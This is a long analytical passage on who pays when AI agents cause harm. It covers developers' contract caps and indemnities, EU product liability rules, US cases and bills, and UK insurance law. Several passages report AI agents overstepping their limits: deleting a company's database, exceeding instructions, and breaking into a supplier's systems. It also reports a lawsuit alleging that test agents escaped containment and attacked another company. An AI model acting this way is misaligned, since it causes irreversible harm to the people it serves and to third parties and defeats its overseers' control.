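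Some of the dirty patents were for more efficient combustion engines, which drivers also want when fuel is expensive. The estimated effect of fuel prices on these patents was between the effects on clean patents and on other combustion patents. A safer agent is like a more efficient engine because it reduces the customer's costs without replacing the technology. A developer could respond to liability by researching both how to make its current technology safer and how to replace it.

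Companies' past research also strongly influenced their new research. Those with many clean or dirty patents tended to produce more of the same type. Their research also followed the work of other inventors in the countries where their own inventors worked. In a simulation, fuel prices had to rise by about 40% from their 2005 level for clean knowledge to overtake dirty knowledge within 15 years.

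After years of training models to carry out long tasks by themselves, an AI developer has specialised staff, software and data that make the next agent cheaper to develop. To shift the developer's research towards tools, liability would have to outweigh both this advantage and the agent's greater value to customers. If liability came early enough, the same effect could favour tools, because a developer that had begun to specialise in them would find it easier to continue.

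Liability is also a weaker signal than the price of fuel. A driver pays for every litre and can easily compare two cars' consumption, whereas a deployer may go years without a claim and never learn which model is safer. Fuel is also a large part of the cost of running a car. In the earlier example of an agent worth $1,000 a month with expected claims of $150, a 10% rise in claims would cost the business only $15. Finally, an electric car does the same job as a petrol car, but a business that replaces an agent with a tool must pay somebody to use the tool.

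| Case | Who paid first | What carried the cost upstream | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike outage | Delta and other customers | Customers' anxiety and concessions to them; Delta's lawsuit is unresolved | Staged updates, and work to move security software out of the Windows kernel |
| Workplace carcinogens | Employers | Little, if a small employer could close before the claims arrived | More small firms in hazardous industries; some exposed companies bought unrelated businesses |
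| Oil spills | Tanker owners and operators | State laws, courts' rules on control, and reputation | Large oil companies carried more of their own oil and inspected hired ships |
| GDPR | Websites | Lost business, with smaller vendors hit hardest | Fewer vendors for some months, a larger share for Google and Facebook, and more privacy products |
| Fuel prices | Drivers | Demand for cars that cost less to run | More clean patents and fewer dirty ones |

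## What AI contracts say about who pays

A deployer that loses money because of an agent will usually look first to its contract with the supplier. Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, compared 14 such documents from nine providers of coding assistants and agents, including OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub and Cursor. Two researchers read them independently and classified their clauses on ownership, liability, data and delegation. The terms were much the same throughout. Users receive whatever rights the provider has in the code its system writes, and they are responsible for whether that code works and is lawful.

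The providers differ more over who pays when somebody sues. Replit, a coding platform, requires users to indemnify it against any loss from their use of the platform. Cursor requires the same for claims over unauthorised use, lawbreaking or content that users submit. OpenAI, by contrast, indemnifies business customers against some claims over its models' output. Anthropic's consumer terms, which Treude cites, cap its liability at the greater of $100 and what the user paid, but businesses sign a different contract with a different cap.

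Treude thinks this division of responsibility makes sense while a programmer closely supervises the assistant, but doubts that it suits an agent that plans and makes many changes by itself. Under the terms, delegating a job to an agent is just another use of the software, so the user is responsible for the result however much the agent decided.

### Clauses written for agents

Some developers now have terms specifically for agents that make the customer's responsibility explicit. Google Cloud makes customers "solely responsible" for its agents' actions, deciding whether an agent suits the job, the access they give it, and supervising it. It also added terms for agents to Workspace, its office software, in December 2025.

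Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), users are responsible for what its agents, which it calls dots, do on their behalf. That includes purchases, and a user who finds an error must raise it with the bank or payment provider. ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, a log of changes to companies' terms, dates these responsibilities to September 30, 2026. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* have much the same effect without a separate clause on agents, because they make a business responsible for all activity under its account.

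Google and OpenAI evidently expected disputes over what agents do, and they dealt with the risk by contract.

The table compares the three companies' standard terms for businesses. OpenAI's cap and indemnities come from the agreement it published in May 2025. ConductAtlas reports that the January 2026 version keeps the 12-month cap and the intellectual property indemnity. The entry for what Google's customers must cover also comes from a ConductAtlas summary.

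| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on damages | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Stated in the customer's main agreement |
| Limit for previews and beta services | No liability | $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is less | $25,000 or the main cap, whichever is less |
| What the developer indemnifies | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
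| Main exceptions to that indemnity | Output the customer changed or combined with other products; safety features ignored or switched off | Output the customer changed or combined with other technology; claims arising from the customer's inputs | Output the customer changed; filters or instructions ignored or switched off |
| Agents' actions | Customer responsible | Customer responsible for all account activity | Customer "solely responsible" |
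| What the customer indemnifies | Claims over its applications, its content or use that breaks the agreement | Claims over its inputs or use that breaks Anthropic's rules | Claims over its data or applications |

Google's terms explicitly separate an agent's output from its actions. The indemnity covers "Generated Output", and a separate clause excludes an agent's actions from that term. Gemini Enterprise, Google's platform for agents, is among the services Google Cloud lists as carrying the indemnity. Suppose a company uses it to run an advertising campaign, and the agent creates an image that copies a photographer's work and then overspends the budget by $40,000. Google may have to defend the company against the photographer, but the company bears the overspending.

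### How much of a loss comes back

Suppose a company pays $120,000 a year for an agent, and the agent causes it a loss of $5 million. If the contract caps the developer's liability at 12 months' fees, the developer pays at most $120,000, or 2.4% of the loss, and the company bears at least $4.88 million.

To recover even 2.4% of its loss, a deployer needs a valid claim. Anthropic supplies its services "as is" and does not promise that they are accurate, so a deployer may struggle to show that Anthropic broke the contract. Anthropic also excludes liability for lost profits and lost data. If all but $50,000 of the loss were lost profits, the deployer could recover at most 1% of the total. The cap also depends on fees already paid, so it is lowest at the start, when the deployer has the least experience with the agent. A deployer whose agent failed after one month might have paid only $10,000,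 which is 0.2% of the loss.

New features have even lower limits. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit the company's liability for a beta service to $1,000, which is 0.02% of the $5 million. Google's $25,000 limit for previews is 0.5% of it. Some agents reach customers as previews. Google Cloud, for example, added preview terms for Co-Scientist, one of its agents, in October 2025. A deployer that tries the newest agents therefore takes on nearly all of the risk.

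One important exception to OpenAI's cap is gross negligence, which Delta alleges against CrowdStrike. A deployer that proved gross negligence by OpenAI could recover more than the fees it paid and could also claim lost profits. Anthropic's commercial terms contain no such exception, though they limit liability only as far as the law allows.

These caps also affect the developer's incentive to prevent the loss. If the chance of a $5 million loss is 1% a year, the expected loss is $50,000, of which the developer expects to pay only $1,200. Suppose that safety training costing $10,000 per customer would halve the risk. The training would save the developer $600 in payments, too little to justify it on that basis alone, but it would save the deployer $24,400. If the developer could raise its fee by half that amount, it would gain $12,200 and the training would be worthwhile. With a cap this low,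 deployers' losses affect the developer almost entirely through prices and sales.

A cap tied to fees can also make a developer's expected liability the same for an agent and a less harmful tool. Suppose a tool with the same annual fee as the agent has a 1% chance of causing a $500,000 loss. The expected harm is a tenth of the agent's, but the developer still expects to pay $1,200. Its contractual liability would give it no reason to prefer selling the tool, even if every deployer with a valid claim pursued it.

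### Why copyright is different

If a court ordered the same deployer to pay $5 million for copyright infringement, and none of the exceptions applied, OpenAI or Anthropic would have to pay the whole amount and the cost of the defence, because neither company's liability cap applies to its indemnity.

Developers began offering customers protection against copyright claims when businesses were first buying generative AI. JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* reports that Microsoft, Adobe, Shutterstock, OpenAI, IBM and Google had done so by late 2023, and that Anthropic followed near the end of the year. Smaller vendors seem less likely to offer it. The contract-rating company TermScout found that 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability but only 33% indemnified customers against intellectual property claims, according to figures Stanford's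 CodeX centre published in March 2025.

One reason to treat copyright differently is that the developer controls much of the risk, because it chose the training data and its customers cannot inspect it. Google separately indemnifies customers against claims that its use of training data infringed someone's rights. Control over an agent is more divided, because the deployer decides which accounts and files the agent can reach, while the developer influences what it does with them. PocketOS, for example, had left an access token in a file but had not told the agent to use it.

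Copyright claims are also easier to predict. Many customers are likely to face similar claims about the same model, so the developer can prepare one defence for all of them, and Anthropic's terms give Anthropic control of the defence. The loss from an agent's mistake depends much more on the customer's business. An agent on the same subscription might be able to delete a collection of recipes or a hospital's appointment records, and the developer may not know which. Developers accepted the copyright risk even though one adverse ruling could expose thousands of customers to claims at once.

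OpenAI and Google limit their risk by attaching conditions to their indemnities. OpenAI withdraws its indemnity if the customer switched off or ignored relevant safety features, and Google does the same for its filters and instructions. A developer could write similar conditions for agents, such as reimbursing mistaken payments only if the customer had set a spending limit and required approval above $1,000. Without conditions, the customer would have less reason to supervise the agent. Conditions can deal with much of that problem, so the customer's partial control over the agent does not fully explain why indemnities for agents' actions are rare.

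Developers may also have offered copyright indemnities because they helped to sell the product. Developers generally reserve them for paying customers, and Google Cloud publicly announced that businesses would receive its indemnities automatically. Several rivals soon offered similar protection, as one would expect if customers were comparing suppliers. This does not prove that customers would otherwise have refused to buy, but it suggests that developers will accept liability when it wins sales.

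The exceptions probably mean the promise costs less to keep than it seems. OpenAI does not cover output that the customer uses with other companies' products. An agent operates other companies' software much of the time, so this exception could exclude much of its output.

If buyers insisted on indemnities for agents' actions, developers might offer them. Developers would then bear more of the deployers' losses and have a stronger reason to prevent them. But the indemnities would also make agents less risky to buy, as the copyright indemnities did for generative AI, and so could increase sales.

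### Uses that the terms restrict

In a few fields where mistakes can do serious harm, the standard terms limit AI to assisting people or forbid some uses. OpenAI requires clinicians who use its health care version of ChatGPT to verify its information and not to rely "primarily or solely" on it when making decisions about patients. OpenAI's products for financial services are for information only, and the user remains responsible for any decision. Google forbids customers to use its generative AI services for clinical purposes but allows administrative tasks such as scheduling.

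Google's restriction resembles DuPont's withdrawal from permanent implants. OpenAI instead stays in the market but requires a person to make the decision, so the system remains a tool. These clauses are the clearest sign in the contracts that the risk of harm affects what kind of system a developer will sell.

OpenAI's restrictions on medical and financial uses are weaker evidence about research. Doctors and programmers use the same models, so OpenAI can require human judgment in a hospital while it develops agents for everyone else. Medical and financial regulation, rather than fear of lawsuits, could also explain the restrictions. In the same document, OpenAI allows its agents to spend users' money if users give appropriate instructions and monitor their accounts.

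### Along the supply chain

Many deployers buy an agent from a company that built it on another company's model, so they have no negotiated contract with the model's developer, but the developer's terms may still apply to them. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* reproduces a clause from three software agreements in which the customer also agrees to Anthropic's commercial terms. The customer accepts whatever version is current, and Anthropic can generally change its terms on 30 days' notice.

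A chain of contracts limits recovery to the smallest amount that any one of them allows. Suppose the deployer with the $5 million loss bought its agent from an intermediary for $120,000 a year, and the intermediary pays the developer $20 million a year to serve all its customers. The developer's liability to the intermediary is capped at $20 million, far more than the loss. But the intermediary owes the deployer only $120,000, so it can claim only that much from the developer. The developer's terms may reduce the amount further, because the intermediary must also show that the developer broke their contract or was otherwise at fault.

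PocketOS was in this position, with Cursor as the intermediary. If Cursor was on Anthropic's standard terms, those terms did not cover the deleted database, because Anthropic's indemnity covers only intellectual property and its terms exclude lost data. Cursor may have negotiated better terms, but PocketOS would have benefited only if its own contract with Cursor gave it a claim.

Contracts can also require a business to pay the developer. A company that builds an application on OpenAI's models must indemnify OpenAI against third-party claims related to that application. An injured stranger who never agreed to OpenAI's liability cap might sue OpenAI directly, but OpenAI could then ask the company to reimburse it. If the company could pay, it would bear the loss instead of OpenAI.

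Anthropic asks less of its customers, who must cover claims related to their inputs or to use that breaks Anthropic's rules. How much this protects Anthropic may depend on what counts as a claim related to an input. If an agent damages another company's records while following a customer's ordinary instruction, Anthropic could argue that the instruction was an input. The customer could reply that the claim concerns the agent's choice of method, which the instruction didn't specify.

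### What large customers can negotiate

A customer that spends a lot on an agent, or buys many other services from the same supplier, is likely to get better terms than the published ones. Clifford Chance advises businesses that buy costly or custom-made agents to ask for higher liability caps, wider indemnities, and the right to audit the system, access its logs and suspend it. A customer buying a standard product may be unable to negotiate.

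Negotiated agreements are mostly secret, but US government purchasing provides a rare public example. In April 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of federal agencies, approved a modified agreement with OpenAI. Under it, the agencies do not have to indemnify OpenAI, and the liability cap no longer applies to fraud or to injuries and deaths that result from OpenAI's negligence.

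Otherwise the cap remains at 12 months' fees, and OpenAI's indemnity still covers only intellectual property. An agency paying $120,000 a year would recover no more of a $5 million financial loss than a private company paying the same fees. The changes may result more from federal procurement rules than from bargaining, so they are weak evidence of what a large bank could negotiate. A bank paying the same fees might persuade a developer to raise the cap to five times annual fees, and could then recover up to $600,000, or 12% of the loss.

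Disputes under these contracts are also hard to observe. OpenAI and Anthropic both require business customers to use arbitration, which is usually private. A developer could therefore be compensating many deployers despite the absence of court cases, though the standard terms make large payments unlikely.

If only large customers such as banks and hospitals can negotiate high caps on the developer's liability, the developer has the strongest contractual reason to prevent accidents that affect them. A small company that runs an off-the-shelf agent with little supervision has no comparable influence through its contract.

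### Leaving the supplier

A dissatisfied customer can still leave when a contract caps liability. Anthropic's business customers can end the standard agreement at any time. If a customer that pays $120,000 a year leaves after an accident, Anthropic loses as much revenue in the first year as the largest damages claim the cap would allow. Other customers may also leave when they hear of the accident, as CrowdStrike's customers could have done, even though they have no claim.

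OpenAI's terms can delay the revenue loss that follows when a customer loses confidence in its product. A customer that has committed to a minimum spend cannot cancel merely for that reason. Under the May 2025 agreement, ending the contract early generally makes the rest of the commitment due immediately. A customer with a three-year commitment might keep paying for an agent it had stopped using, and OpenAI would lose the revenue only at renewal.

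To switch to safer agents, customers also need to know which developers make them. Google lets its cloud customers publish tests of its services if they disclose enough information for others to repeat the tests and let Google test the customers' own products and publish the results. The first condition makes published tests more useful, but the second may discourage some customers from publishing any.

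### Paying for results

A supplier could instead tie its fee to the agent's performance. Suppose it charges $1 for each refund request its agent handles correctly. If the agent wrongly pays out $200, the deployer loses $200 and the supplier loses its $1 fee. The supplier earns more when the agent makes fewer mistakes, but it has no more reason to prevent expensive mistakes than small ones. A guarantee to reimburse the deployer for wrongly paid refunds would give it that reason.

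The guarantees in the standard terms are much weaker. OpenAI promises that its services will match their documentation in all material respects, which gives customers little assurance that an agent won't make a bad decision. Google gives a one-year warranty on its Premium Software, which includes components of an AI agent for cars. If the software does not match its documentation, Google will repair or replace it, or refund or credit prepaid fees, but the customer still bears any losses the fault has caused.

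Charging for results is easier with an agent than with a tool. When a clerk uses a tool but makes the final decision on each refund, the tool's supplier cannot control the outcome and may be unwilling to tie its fee to it. An agent's supplier has more control, especially if it runs the whole process itself. A shift toward payment by results could therefore expose developers to more of the cost of failure and also encourage them to build agents.

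Under the standard terms, liability also gives developers little reason to charge more for agents than for tools. In the earlier example, the developer expects to pay $1,200 in claims for either product. A higher price for the agent could instead reflect the computing power it uses or the work it saves.

Comparing the price of the same product with and without a cap would be more informative. Removing the cap would raise the developer's expected payments by $48,800 a year for the agent and $3,800 for the tool. If the developer added those amounts to its fees, the gap between the two prices would widen by $45,000, which is the difference in expected harm. Clifford Chance observes that buyers often face a trade-off between the cost of a system and a fair division of liability, so some suppliers may already charge more for accepting risk. A deployer that chooses the cheaper, capped contract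 bears the $45,000 difference itself, and may overlook it when choosing between the agent and the tool.

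## Legal routes from the victim or the deployer to the developer

A contract binds only the parties that agree to it. Suppose an agent that runs the heating in a block of flats shuts it off in January and a tenant falls ill. The landlord may have agreed to cap the developer's liability at a year's fees, but the tenant did not, so the cap does not limit any claim the law gives the tenant against the developer. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) reports the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's view that contracts between vendors and deployers "do not bind consumers or regulators". The firm adds that courts may question a disclaimer by a company that designed or controlled the agent.

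Even if the developer has to pay the tenant damages, a contractual indemnity like OpenAI's may let it recover the money from the company that built the agent.

A victim can bring a claim directly against the developer. A deployer or other company that has paid the victim can use recourse, the right to recover money from someone else who was responsible. A court can also treat the vendor as the deployer's agent in the legal sense, a party that acts on another's behalf, and hold it responsible for the work it took over.

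### Europe's new product liability rules

The direct claim will soon be easiest to bring in Europe. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), software is a product, even if customers only use it over the internet, and companies that provide AI systems count as manufacturers. A victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that anybody was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect.

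The Directive does not make a deployer liable for merely using another company's agent. The tenant could sue the landlord for negligence or under the lease, but the no-fault claim is against the agent's manufacturer. The landlord could also face a no-fault claim if it had built the agent for its own use, substantially modified it, or presented itself as the maker by putting its name on it. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) applies this rule to businesses that sell agents under their own brand, which will be liable without fault when those agents injure people. If the manufacturer is outside the European Union, the victim can also sue its importer or its authorised representative in the Union.

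A developer that supplies only the underlying model is in the position of a component maker. It is liable if the model was defective and made the agent defective too. It has a defence if the fault lay in the agent's design or in the instructions that the agent's builder gave the developer. For instance, the developer of the heating agent's model might argue that the builder should never have let the agent switch off a boiler in winter.

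When several companies are liable, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. Suppose the tenant's loss is €200,000 and the small company that built the agent has only €50,000. The tenant can collect the full €200,000 from the developer. If national law divides responsibility equally, the developer can then claim €100,000 from the builder, but it will get only €50,000 and must bear the other €150,000. Hay and Spier favour a similar rule, residual liability, in which the manufacturer covers what a poorer party cannot pay. In their rule the poorer party is the user, while here it is another supplier.

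### Recourse and waivers

The Directive gives a right of recourse only to companies on its list of liable parties. A landlord that has compensated the tenant under the lease is usually not on that list, so it must rely on national law or on its contract, which caps what it can recover. But the Directive also lets anyone who has taken over the victim's rights bring the victim's claim. If the tenant's health insurer pays for the treatment, and national law transfers the tenant's rights to it, the insurer can sue the developer. The landlord's contract does not limit that claim either.

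No contract or national law can limit what a liable company owes the injured person. But the Directive expressly allows a manufacturer to waive, by contract, its recourse against the maker of a defective software component if that maker was a micro or small enterprise when it put the component on the market. The leading AI developers are too large to qualify.

It is less clear whether a large developer can cap the recourse of a company that builds on its model. One reading is that it cannot, because the special permission for small firms to agree to a waiver would be pointless if every firm could do so. On the other reading, the ban on limiting liability protects only the injured person, and the Directive leaves recourse to national law, which may respect the cap. If the cap holds, most of the cost would fall on whichever company the victim sues, the agent's builder or the developer.

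### The harms that count

Under the Directive, only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological damage), damage to property that the owner does not use exclusively for work, and loss of data that the victim does not use professionally. If an agent deletes photographs, a family can claim the cost of restoring its own pictures, but a wedding photographer cannot claim for a client's.

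The Directive excludes most of the losses that deployers fear. PocketOS could not have used it to claim for its database, because PocketOS is a company and used the data for business. Jake Moffatt could not have claimed for the money he lost on air fares, because financial loss alone is not grounds for a claim. Discrimination or a breach of privacy alone is not enough either. If a contract leaves the deployer with a $5 million loss, the deployer generally cannot use the Directive to recover it from the developer.

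The new rules will therefore matter most for AI that can hurt people or damage their belongings, such as systems in clinics, homes and vehicles. A developer that sells bookkeeping agents faces little risk of liability under them.

### Unexpected behaviour

Several of the Directive's provisions suit agents. Its preamble states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes. Manufacturers can normally avoid liability for a defect that arises after a product leaves their control, but not if the defect comes from software they still control. A developer that runs an agent on its own servers and updates it every few weeks keeps that control.

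A developer can also defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge available while the developer controlled the product. This defence might cover an agent that fails in an entirely new way. As more failures become public, developers will find it harder to argue that similar ones were undiscoverable. National governments can remove the defence for particular types of product if they show that the public interest requires it.

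Victims also get help with proof. A court must presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that it is likely. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of such complexity, and under it victims do not have to explain how an AI system works. This could help a victim whose injury followed a long series of steps by an agent.

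But these rules cover tools too. Under one of them, a manufacturer whose defective product helps cause an injury owes the victim the full amount even if somebody else's mistake contributed, so keeping a person in charge does not reduce what a developer owes the victim. If a defective tool recommends ten times the right dose of a drug and a tired doctor approves it, the patient can recover everything from the tool's developer, just as if an agent had ordered the drug by itself.

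The Directive does not treat information as a product, so a developer of tools, unlike a developer of agents, might argue that its software worked properly and only the content of its answer was wrong. Courts will have to decide whether that argument works for a system that composes its own answers. If it does, developers will face less liability for systems that advise than for systems that act.

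### The state of the law on the eve of the deadline

Member states must write the Directive into national law by December 9, 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The new rules apply to products that reach the market after December 8. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected that date from December 9.

Many governments are late in writing the EU's new Product Liability Directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, a law firm's survey from around September, lists only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished, and twelve other states with draft laws. The Drug and Device Law Blog (2026) adds seven that had not yet published a draft, including France, Ireland and Austria. Germany's Bundestag scheduled a vote for October 8 (Hausding 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*)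 and passed the law that week, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). The German rules will cover apps and AI systems from December 9 (Nicolas 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria's government still had no bill before parliament on December 4, according to the software maker Januschewsky (2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

A directive binds governments and does not by itself give one private party a claim against another. If a country is late in putting the directive into national law, victims there generally depend on its old law until it does so, and under that law it was often uncertain whether software was a product. The old law also continues to apply everywhere to products put on the market before the new rules took effect. A model released in November 2026 will come under the new rules only once its developer has substantially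 modified it, which may happen soon because developers now replace their models so quickly.

In 2022 the Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to make fault and causation easier to prove in claims that product liability does not cover, such as discrimination claims. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law and centre-right members replied that the AI Act was enough. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants such a law to cover testing and development too. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) traces the renewed interest in a liability law to recent incidents with agents, some of which happened before any deployer was involved.

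### The vendor as the employer's agent

American law already has a route for discrimination, a harm that the European Directive leaves out. Derek Mobley applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used software from Workday, a human resources company, and received only rejections. He sued Workday, not the employers, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability. Workday replied that it was not the employer.

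Federal employment law applies to an employer's agents as well as to the employer. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that on July 12, 2024, a federal court in California let Mobley proceed on the theory that Workday was such an agent. The employers had allegedly handed Workday the job of rejecting applicants, which they traditionally did themselves. In May 2025 the court allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a group. The court did not decide in either order whether the software discriminated.

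A vendor in Workday's position faces claims directly from people who have no contract with it, over many customers' decisions. If 500 employers each face claims from ten applicants, no single employer has much reason to demand a better system, but the vendor faces 5,000 claims.

This route depends on who makes the decision. Under the theory in *Mobley*, a vendor is exposed to liability because its software rejects applicants. A spreadsheet that sorts applicants by a rule the employer sets would be much harder to describe as the employer's agent. A vendor could therefore reduce its exposure by having its software summarize each application and leave every rejection to recruiters. Among the legal routes now in use, this one gives vendors the clearest reason to build tools that leave decisions to people.

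The incentive has limits. Workday's software performs one bounded task, so it is hardly an agent in the technical sense, and a vendor can avoid liability under the theory without changing its research on systems that plan and act. A court might also disregard a recruiter's review if the recruiter approves every recommendation unread. The theory depends on the wording of employment statutes, so it may not help the victim of a mistaken refund or a deleted file.

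Schneier argues that an AI agent is an agent of whoever deploys it, and that the law should hold that person or company responsible as it would for a human representative. Frankfurt Kurnit similarly expects courts to ask whether the deployer authorised what the system did. This approach makes it easier to sue the deployer but does not help a claim against the developer.

### California removes an excuse

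California's AB 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026, bars any defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In practice the law concerns systems with some independence, because no one would make that argument about a system without any. It applies equally to developers and deployers.

AB 316 does not create a new claim. The victim must still prove negligence or some other wrong, and the defendant can still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm or that someone else was at fault. A developer might say that it could not have predicted what its agent would do, which comes close to the argument that AB 316 forbids. Blycha and colleagues reply that negligence law requires the kind of harm to be foreseeable, but not the exact way it happens. Since there are public cases of agents exceeding their instructions and doing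 irreversible damage, a company should expect more such cases, and an agent's unpredictability becomes part of the foreseeable risk.

The law is less helpful when several companies' agents work together. Srinivasan, in a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, imagines one company's agent handing part of a job to a second company's agent, which calls on a third, without any person choosing the combination. Courts know how to deal with a defective component that a manufacturer selected in advance, but not with one that an agent picked while working. Without a record of what passed between the agents, a victim may be unable to show which one went wrong.

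Autonomy can thus lower a developer's expected liability. If victims can trace all of the harm from a single tool but only half of the harm from a chain of agents, the agents' developers are liable for only half of the harm their agents cause. Srinivasan would require a log of every handoff and an identity for every agent that is traceable to its developer, and suggests that the law might presume that the developer of the coordinating agent bears the main responsibility. The European Directive partly remedies the problem by requiring courts to presume that a product is defective if it lacks the logging that safety law requires.

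### Claims that only an agent could provoke

The main US hacking law is hard to apply to an agent that misbehaves, but it can be easier to apply to one that does what its developer designed it to do. Perplexity, an AI company, sells a shopping agent that logged in to users' Amazon accounts at their request and bought things for them. In March 2026 a federal court ordered a preliminary injunction against the company because Amazon had not authorised the access, even though the users had. By June the case was before the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court.

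Perplexity supplied the agent directly, so Amazon did not need to go through a deployer. If the ruling stands, websites will be able to block agents that their own customers want to use. The main harm to the developer is losing a market, which damages and liability caps do not measure. A tool that compared prices and left the customer to place the order would not need to log in to anyone's account.

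California's suit against OpenAI concerns an earlier stage, the testing of agents before anyone deploys them. The state filed *People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation* on November 16, 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, that agents escaped and attacked the AI hosting company Hugging Face, and that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during tests.

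California's lawsuit against OpenAI is only weeks old, and its claims are allegations. *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (The News International, 2026) quotes Attorney General Rob Bonta's charge that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety". The state's announcement of the suit, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General, 2026), argues that the public should not bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments.

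California's unfair competition law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation, so the total depends on what a court counts as a violation. If it counted eighty escapes, the penalty would be at most $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted a million misled users, the penalty could reach $2.5 billion. An injunction could matter more than either penalty, because a court could order OpenAI to change how it trains and tests agents.

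This is the only one of these routes that directly reaches the developer's research. It doesn't require a sale, a deployer or a contract, and it concerns research on systems that act by themselves. But the complaint is about weak containment and monitoring, not agents as such, so OpenAI could address it by improving both and still test the same agents.

### What Congress might add

Stanciuc reports that David Sacks, who formerly led the White House's AI policy, shares Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's view that existing liability law works better than new rules. In October the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair the harm, and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

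Liability theory offers some support for this position. A regulator that writes rules in advance has to predict how agents will fail, whereas a liable developer can use what it already knows to choose the cheapest precaution. This argument assumes that the developer is liable, but Gabriel Weil warns that perhaps nobody is. Suppose an agent breaks into a supplier's computers to finish an ordinary task. If the deployer gave a sensible instruction and supervised the agent as carefully as others do, it was not negligent, and vicarious liability does not extend to software. The supplier may then have to prove that the developer designed the agent carelessly, using evidence that only the developer holds.

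A gap like this leaves the victim unpaid and also favors agents over employees. Suppose an employee and an agent each cause 30 of expected harm in the same job. If the employer pays for the employee's harm but nobody pays for the agent's, the agent gains an advantage of 30 that has nothing to do with the quality of its work. Schneier makes the same complaint about businesses that would blame faulty AI for harm they would be held responsible for if a human employee had caused it.

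A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they had not reasonably restricted their models' ability to hack. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make developers liable for harm no matter how careful they had been.

The earlier example shows the difference. In it, an agent is worth 100 to a deployer and causes 30 of harm, while a tool is worth 80 and causes 5. Testing that costs 4 cuts the agent's harm to 15. Assume that the deployer pays for none of the harm and that reasonable care means doing this testing.

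| Rule for developers | Agent | Tool | Agent's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Liability only for carelessness | 96 | 80 | 16 |
| Liability regardless of care | 81 | 75 | 6 |

Both rules lead the developer to test the agent, and the agent remains the better product under both. Liability regardless of care reduces its advantage far more, because the developer also pays for the accidents that testing fails to prevent.

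The Hawley-Murphy bill applies based on whether a model can break into computers, regardless of whether it acts autonomously. Such a model is dangerous even when a criminal directs every step, so a developer could not satisfy the bill simply by selling its model as a tool. The CLAIM Act's standard is based on harm, so if it covers all AI systems, it will affect agents more than other systems only to the extent that they cause more harm. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. That framework would depend on autonomy, but only for cyberattacks.

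Of these ideas, liability regardless of care would do the most to close Weil's gap, because the supplier would not have to prove that anyone was careless. The Hawley-Murphy bill would close it for break-ins that reasonable limits would have stopped. AB 316 would not help much, because it removes a defence, which does not help a victim who has no claim.

### The British insurer's right to recover

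Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the people injured, including the person in the driving seat. The victim does not have to prove that anyone was at fault. The insurer can then recover the money from any other party liable to the victim, such as the manufacturer.

Under ordinary liability, the victim has to both get compensation and find out who was responsible. The scheme separates these two jobs, and insurers are better at the second. Suppose proving that a steering model was defective would cost £300,000, and each accident causes £20,000 of damage. No single victim would sue the manufacturer, but an insurer that had paid for 50 such accidents would have £1 million to recover and could reasonably sue.

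The Act applies only when a car drives itself in a mode that nobody has to monitor. If a driver uses a feature that just helps with steering, the ordinary rules apply and the victim usually has to show that the driver was careless. Policyholders still have some reason to take care, because the insurer may refuse to cover their own injuries if they altered the software without permission or failed to install an update they knew was critical to safety.

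A similar law for AI agents would require deployers to insure and let their insurers pursue developers. Victims could then be compensated even if the deployer could not pay or they could not prove a defect. But insurers could bring only the claims that existing law already allows against developers. British product liability law dates from 1987, and it is doubtful whether it covers software supplied separately from a physical object. An insurer might therefore have a right to pursue the developer of an office agent but be unable to recover anything.

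### Agents or every product

Europe's Directive raises costs for every defective product, including chatbots. It raises them more for agents than for tools only if agents injure people more often or if courts exempt tools that just provide information. AB 316 and the British Act apply specifically to systems that act by themselves, but AB 316 creates no legal claim and the British Act covers only vehicles. The Workday theory applies when a business delegates a decision, and the Perplexity ruling applies when an agent accesses other people's systems. Both make certain agents more expensive than tools that do a similar job.

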